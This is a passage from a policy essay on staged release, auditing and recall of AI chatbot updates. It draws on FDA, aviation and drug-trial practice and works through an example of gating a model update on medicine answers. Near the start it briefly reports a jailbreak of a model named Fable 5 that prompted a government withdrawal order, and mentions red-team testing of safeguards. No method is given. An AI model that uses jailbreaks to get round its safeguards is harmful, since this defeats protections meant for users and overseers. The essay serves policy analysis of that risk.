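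The order did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. The company reviewed a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor, known software flaws, and found that other public models could detect the same flaws without a jailbreak. Outside testers and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch, and none had found a universal jailbreak.

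Anthropic argued that no provider can prevent every narrow jailbreak, so the same standard would stop almost all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted the law to set out a transparent, fair process based on technical facts. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, lawyers at Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and warned that AI companies might now need ways to check their users' nationality.

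Anthropic had a commercial interest in making the jailbreak sound minor, and the government may have had information it did not share. Even so, the order compares badly with an airworthiness directive. When the FAA grounded the 737 MAX 9, it identified the part that concerned it and the inspection each aircraft had to pass before flying again. Anthropic says it got no comparable explanation, so it could not know what it had to fix.

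Fable 5 was still offline ten days after the order. Anthropic later returned to the market with newer versions, and by November 2026 the public could use Claude Fable 5.2. The episode shows that a government can have a model withdrawn very quickly. It is a poor precedent for dealing with wrong answers, because the order concerned who could use the models and what those users might do with them, not whether the answers were correct.

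### The harm that withdrawal can do

Withdrawing a model also takes away its correct answers. Suppose a new version gets 1.0% of answers wrong, compared with 1.5% for the previous version, but has a dangerous fault that affects 20 answers in a million, all about one drug. For every million answers, returning to the previous version would prevent those 20 and add about 5,000 other wrong ones. Most of the 5,000 might be trivial, but the provider would have to check. The provider might do better to block questions about that drug and refer people to a pharmacist while it repairs the fault. Under European law, the Commission can ask a provider to reduce a risk or restrict a model instead of withdrawing it.

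A sudden withdrawal also disrupts work. A hospital or software company that has built a tool on one model may have tested it only with that model. If the model is withdrawn without notice, the organization must either do without the tool or switch to another model before checking that the replacement is safe. Security teams that use a model to find flaws in their own networks lose access at the same time as any attackers who were misusing it.

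Some people also become attached to a particular model. After users objected to losing GPT-4o in August 2025, OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. It permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. By then only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day, but that was probably hundreds of thousands of people. Some of the people most upset by its removal may have been harmed by using it, since a person who relies on a chatbot for reassurance can become isolated from friends and still suffer when the chatbot is withdrawn.

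A provider can reduce this harm by giving notice, keeping the old version available for a limited time and directing distressed users to human help. An urgent danger may leave no time for any of this. Anthropic's customers had no notice in June, though they could switch to its older models.

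## Which staging rules suit a large provider of conversational models?

A provider can avoid most sudden withdrawals by catching bad versions while few people are using them. Nine rules from medicine, aviation and other regulated industries might help. The table shows how each rule measures up against the six conditions given at the start: a fixed product, a stated use, a countable outcome, someone able to see the error, time to observe, and the power to withdraw.

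| Rule | Conditions that cause trouble | Does it transfer? | Main change needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval for a stated use | A stated use | Fails as one approval for the whole chatbot | Separate gates for subjects such as medicines and law |
| Growing trial phases | A fixed product, time to observe | If altered | Freeze the version during each stage and choose users at random |
| Independent stopping board | None, once experts have counted the errors | As it is | – |
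| Change plan agreed in advance | A fixed product, a stated use | If altered | Agree on tests instead of a list of changes |
| Permission that grows with measured performance | A countable outcome, someone able to see the error | If altered | Use audited error rates, not complaints |
| Warning label for new products | Someone able to see the error | Fails as a safeguard | – |
| Confidential near-miss reports | Someone able to see the error | If altered | Collect reports from professionals and staff |
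| Active surveillance | A countable outcome, time to observe | If altered | Check answers instead of waiting for injuries |
| Recall | The power to withdraw, for downloaded models | As it is for hosted models, but not for downloaded ones | Warn people who received wrong answers |

### Approval by subject

A chatbot's performance in one use is weak evidence of its performance in another. A model that writes excellent code may still get drug interactions wrong, so one approval cannot cover everything people ask. A provider could set separate gates for subjects in which wrong answers are dangerous and users rarely notice them, such as medicines, legal deadlines and voting. A general gate, based on a random sample of all conversations, would cover the rest.

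Subject gates would also let a provider release part of an update. If a new version passes on code but fails on medicines, the provider can keep sending questions about medicines to the old version. Anthropic did something similar in July 2026, when it restored Fable 5 but routed some cybersecurity questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Sorting questions by subject would be imperfect. A question about how to treat a sore knee doesn't mention a medicine, but the answer may recommend ibuprofen, so the sorting software has to check the answer too. Other questions belong to two subjects, such as whether a landlord can evict a tenant who needs dialysis at home. The new version should answer those only if it has passed the gates for both subjects.

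FDA's idea of testing generative AI devices for competence, which RAPS reported in August, is the nearest official model. Medical boards license doctors after testing a sample of what they need to know, although nobody can foresee every question a patient will ask. But a provider can replace a model a week after its exam, whereas a doctor's knowledge changes slowly. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the idea behind FDA's proposed risk grid but recommends excluding software that is not legally a medical device. General chatbots currently fall into that category, so subject gates for them would require a new law or a provider willing to adopt them.

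FDA expects a device maker's change plan to list its future changes, but a chatbot provider cannot list every way an update might alter the chatbot's answers. According to Digital Health Insights, FDA has asked what should happen when a company cannot fully specify its changes in advance.

I would have the provider and an outside auditor agree on the tests instead. Before any change, even one new sentence in the standing instructions, the old and new versions would answer the same few thousand past questions on each subject. The old version would answer them twice, to show how much its own answers vary. The change could go ahead if the new version's answers differed in substance from the old version's no more than the old version's two sets differed from each other. Otherwise it would have to pass the full gates for the subjects affected. The auditor should keep the questions secret so that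 the provider cannot train a model to pass.

### Who counts the errors?

Of the nine rules, ETOPS is the best model for deciding how far a provider may widen a release. Under ETOPS, the FAA lets twin-engine aircraft fly further from airports as their engines prove reliable. A provider could similarly be allowed more users as its audited error rate proves low, and the number allowed should fall if that rate rises. Counting complaints instead of audited errors would reward updates whose errors were harder to notice.

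Drug regulators search health records for injuries, but hospital records don't include what a chatbot told the patient. The provider therefore has to examine the chatbot's answers. It will learn less about actual injuries this way, but it can find a dangerous answer on the day the chatbot gives it.

A confidential near-miss scheme would have to rely on professionals and the provider's own staff, since most users never learn of an error. An outside body should run it, as NASA does for aviation, and auditors could use the reports to decide which answers to check.

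A "new version" label would probably improve safety as little as Europe's black triangle seems to. It could still help a pharmacist identify which version gave the advice, and users would learn from it that they were part of a trial.

### Stages, boards and recalls

Trials that expand in stages suit a chatbot if the provider keeps the new version unchanged during each stage and compares it with the old one among randomly chosen users. These trials will still miss harms that develop slowly.

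An independent board can work much as it does in a drug trial. It needs results for each version, relevant expertise and no financial interest in the launch, all of which a provider could arrange now. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group would not qualify, because it consists of insiders. In a policy framework for catastrophic risks, Anthropic (2026) suggests that companies could pay evaluators through a common fund, and that a government agency could assign highly rated evaluators at random so that no company could choose a lenient one. These safeguards would also suit a board for ordinary errors.

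A provider can recall and restore a hosted chatbot quickly. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 came back on 1 July, 19 days after the government's order. Warning people who have already read a wrong answer is harder, because the provider must still have their conversations. Anthropic required customer data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to get round its safeguards. It could also use these records to warn users, though keeping them reduces users' privacy.

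### Would an FDA for AI work?

Proposals for an "FDA for AI" usually call for a government agency to approve the most capable models before release. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, makes a detailed case for this in *Safe before sale* (2023). It interviewed 20 experts and judged large general-purpose models to be at least as complex as the riskiest class of medical devices, and more novel. Under its proposal, developers would have to convince a regulator that a model was safe before selling it, and high-risk products built on the model would need a second approval. Developers would also have to disclose near misses and restrict or retire a model that proved harmful.

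The Ada Lovelace Institute acknowledges that high compliance costs could favour large companies, that FDA-style tests suit products with narrow uses, and that a regulator may depend on the industry for expertise.

*Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), by the American research institute AI Now, takes no position on whether AI needs a new agency and calls the phrase "FDA for AI" "a blunt metaphor". AI Now thinks FDA methods suit finished applications, because testers know what those are for. Nobody can list a general model's possible harms in advance. ChatGPT fits neither category well, because it is a finished product with no particular purpose. Subject gates would treat its advice on medicines as a separate application.

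AI Now argues that drug companies run large trials because they cannot sell a drug without them, and that everyone learns more about the drug as a result. This argument applies especially well to undetected errors, because no comparable rule makes a chatbot provider pay pharmacists to read 20,000 answers. AI Now also finds that the FDA has the most power over a company just before a product goes on sale, and much less afterwards. Staged deployment could preserve some of that power by requiring new evidence each time the provider wanted more users.

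A plan that accepts thin evidence before release in return for careful monitoring afterwards should make the next stage depend on that monitoring, because companies often neglect promises to study a product later. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments for further studies. Monitoring of medical devices is also weak. STAT News' *A Provocative Proposal Asks the FDA to Let Some AI Devices* (2026) cites a 2024 government audit reporting that the FDA itself recognised that its methods were "inadequate".

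Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, doubts that its methods fit advanced AI. He and Ezell define approval regulation as required testing combined with a regulator's power to veto. Approval regulation works for drugs because the FDA can identify the product, observe the tests, and catch companies that sell without approval. The agency also knows most of the harms to look for. With AI, customers can modify a model, a small lab might train one unnoticed, and the worst harms may be ones nobody has imagined.

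These doubts apply most strongly to approval rules aimed at catastrophic risks, the main concern of Carpenter and Ezell. Bad advice about medicines is more like the liver damage that drug regulators routinely look for, because experts can recognise and count it. A company with a billion users is also easy to identify. Modification remains a problem, because a company that builds a health app on the provider's model can change the instructions and introduce new errors.

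*Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024) leaves open the possibility of approval in the long run. A 1906 law let the US government inspect drugs and remove them from sale, but review before sale came only in the 1930s and the requirement to prove effectiveness in 1962. Carpenter suggests trying parts of an approval system without committing to a whole agency, since AI rules may be easier to reverse than other rules. A duty to publish audited error rates would be an inexpensive part to try first.

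In spring 2026, Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, floated licensing AI models much as FDA approves medicines, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. The technology industry and some of his colleagues objected. The draft order that followed was voluntary and would have had the National Security Agency test models in secret, according to *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026). FDA, by contrast, asks for public comment on its rules, and people can challenge its decisions in court. President Trump called off the signing of that draft on 21 May. The order he signed on 2 June creates no power to require licences or clearance before release, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026).

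OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about the veto. OpenAI published its plan the same day in its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), and Anthropic published its framework eight days later. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out that OpenAI's evaluator could not block a release, whereas Anthropic would let the government block or reverse one. Anthropic also offers ways to limit that power, such as requiring the agency to go to court and letting it act only on listed violations, not on its own view of the risk.

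Two days later, the government took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market without any such process. The episode supports a warning from the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, that officials would use approval to punish companies they disliked. But it also shows that a government without an approval law can still stop a model. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* argues that such improvisation makes American AI look unreliable to allies, some of whom were using Mythos to find flaws in critical systems.

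Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, expects companies and officials to rush any check required before a model's release. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), she proposes assessing each company's most capable models regularly instead, perhaps every quarter. To catch wrong answers, a provider needs both pre-release checks and regular audits. A quarterly audit can reveal a slow decline in accuracy, but a bad update could mislead people for weeks before the next audit.

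Both companies' proposals focus on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so an evaluator following either one could approve a model that tells people on warfarin to take ibuprofen.

### Objections to staging

Critics of requiring approval argue that delay withholds benefits. RealClearHealth's *The FDA's AI Double-Talk* (2026) cites a review in which 97% of AI devices for eye care were available in the European Union but 8% in the United States. These figures don't show how many of the missing devices would have helped American patients. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that delaying an AI model could withhold more benefit than delaying a medicine, because the model has so many uses.

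Delaying a chatbot update deprives users of whatever improvement the new version makes over the old one. Suppose the provider handles 100 million conversations a day, with one answer in each, and the new version's error rate is one percentage point lower. A seven-week delay would then mean about 49 million extra wrong answers. That is a serious harm, so each stage should last only as long as it takes to gather the necessary evidence. A provider should also release an update early on any subject where it is clearly better, just as a drug trial can stop early when a treatment clearly works. But nobody knows before testing whether an update is better or worse, and a version that was worse by the same amount would add a million wrong answers a day until someone noticed.

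Another objection is that models change too fast to study. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* says that models often last only 10 to 15 months, and a study of slow harms may take longer. Much of what such a study finds would still apply to the next model, however:

people harmed = wrong answers × share that people act on × share of those people who are hurt

The provider has to remeasure the number of wrong answers for every version. But the chance that ibuprofen causes a bleed in someone on warfarin does not depend on which model recommended it. The share of wrong answers that people act on may change somewhat, because a new version could be more persuasive.

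Rivals may also refuse to wait. Trump said he had postponed the May order because he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. But OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and took seven weeks to release a replacement, so a leading company can withstand a delay of that length at least once. Stricter rules also do not always drive business towards laxer countries. Carpenter and Ezell note that Europe, which once regulated medicines less strictly than the United States, moved towards the American standard. A common rule would remove the disadvantage of waiting among companies selling in the same market, but a foreign rival could still get ahead elsewhere.

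Applying the same rules to every company can burden small companies more than large ones. Critics are likely to accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to protect its own position, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Having experts read 40,000 answers is a minor expense for a provider with a billion users but could ruin a start-up. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests lighter requirements for small companies with few users, which makes sense because their mistakes reach fewer people.

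The objection about consent is harder to answer. Patients in a drug trial normally agree to take part after hearing the risks, while many people in a chatbot trial do not know they are in one. Connor Dunlop, who wrote *Safe before sale* with Merlin Stein, prefers to give researchers early access instead of testing widely on the public. In *An FDA for AI?*, an interview with Hendrix (2023), he explains that a wide release is hard to undo. Researchers can find many faults, but they do not ask the same questions as the public or misread answers in the same ways. Releasing a new version to everyone at once is also an experiment, with more people and no comparison group.

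Providers could still treat early users more fairly by telling them when they have a trial version, letting them switch back, and excluding children. If many people switched back, those who remained would no longer be a random sample, so providers would have to check whether they asked different questions from other users. Providers should track people's health afterwards only if they agree.

Nobody has a good answer for models that people can download. The Ada Lovelace Institute would require sites such as Hugging Face to withdraw harmful models, but that only prevents new downloads. A provider could offer a model on its own servers first and publish the files after it had passed every gate. This would catch many ordinary errors before copies spread, but it would not prevent deliberate misuse, because people can remove the safeguards from their own copies.

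### One update, from simulation to full release

Suppose a provider with 100 million conversations a day wants to replace version A of its chatbot with version B, which gives shorter and warmer answers. One conversation in 200 is about medicines, and A gives a dangerous answer in 0.5% of those, or 2,500 a day. The table shows the gates for medicines. Its thresholds are illustrative, and other subjects would need their own.

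| Stage | Evidence | Who judges | B moves on if | B is stopped if |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation, week 1 | A and B answer the same 10,000 past questions | Pharmacists | Dangerous answers rise by less than 0.2 percentage points | It misses the target and returns to training |
| Trial with paid volunteers, weeks 1–3 | 2,000 people choose what to do in invented cases, half with each version | Outside researchers | Unsafe choices rise by less than 5 points | It misses the target and returns to training |
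| 0.1% of users, weeks 4–5 | 5,000 answers from each version | Pharmacists, then an independent board | Dangerous answers rise by less than 0.5 points | Rollback if a weekly count passes a preset limit or the final target is missed |
| 1% of users, weeks 6–7 | 20,000 answers from each version | Pharmacists, then the board | Dangerous answers rise by less than 0.2 points | Rollback on the same grounds |
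| Everyone, from week 8 | 5,000 answers from each version every month, with 1% of users kept on A | Pharmacists, then the board | – | Rollback if a count passes its limit or a new fault could cause serious injury |

B passes only if the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the increase meets the target. The pharmacists do not know which version produced each answer. If the board recommends a rollback, the provider must carry it out within a day or publish its reasons for refusing.

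In the simulation, the pharmacists find 50 dangerous answers from A and 54 from B, and both versions fail on 30 of the questions. The true increase could plausibly be as high as 0.17 points, so B passes. In the volunteer trial, 20% of people make an unsafe choice with A and 21% with B. The increase could be as high as 4.5 points, which is just within the limit.

The provider then gives B to 0.1% of users. The pharmacists find 25 dangerous answers from A and 33 from B, so the true increase could be as high as 0.46 points. B passes again because this stage can detect only a large deterioration.

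At the next stage, the pharmacists spend about 1,300 hours reading 40,000 answers. They find 100 dangerous answers from A and 146 from B. The increase is 0.23 percentage points, with a plausible range of 0.08 to 0.38. The board therefore recommends a rollback, and the provider returns everyone to A the same day.

The pharmacists notice that most of the extra errors come from B misreading the dose in photographs of medicine packets. The simulation could not have caught this because, like OpenAI's, it left out conversations with attached files. The provider adds photographs to the simulation and retrains B, which has to start again from the first gate. Weidinger and colleagues describe a similar lesson from medical devices, where reports of failures linked to patients' race led to new guidance on whom to include in testing.

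During its two weeks with 1% of users, B answered roughly 70,000 questions about medicines. It gave about 510 dangerous answers, about 160 more than A would have given. If the provider had released B to everyone for those two weeks, B would have given about 16,000 more dangerous answers than A. The audit identified only 146 of the 510, so pharmacists now check the other conversations that include photographs, and the provider warns the people who received dangerous advice.

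These gates only compare a version with the one before it, so a version could pass them and still not be safe enough. If each of ten updates added 0.2 percentage points, the rate of dangerous answers would rise from 0.5% to 2.5%. The provider should also compare every update with one fixed earlier version, much as FDA compares a new device with the version it originally reviewed. It should set a maximum rate and lower it over time, since A was already giving 2,500 dangerous answers a day.
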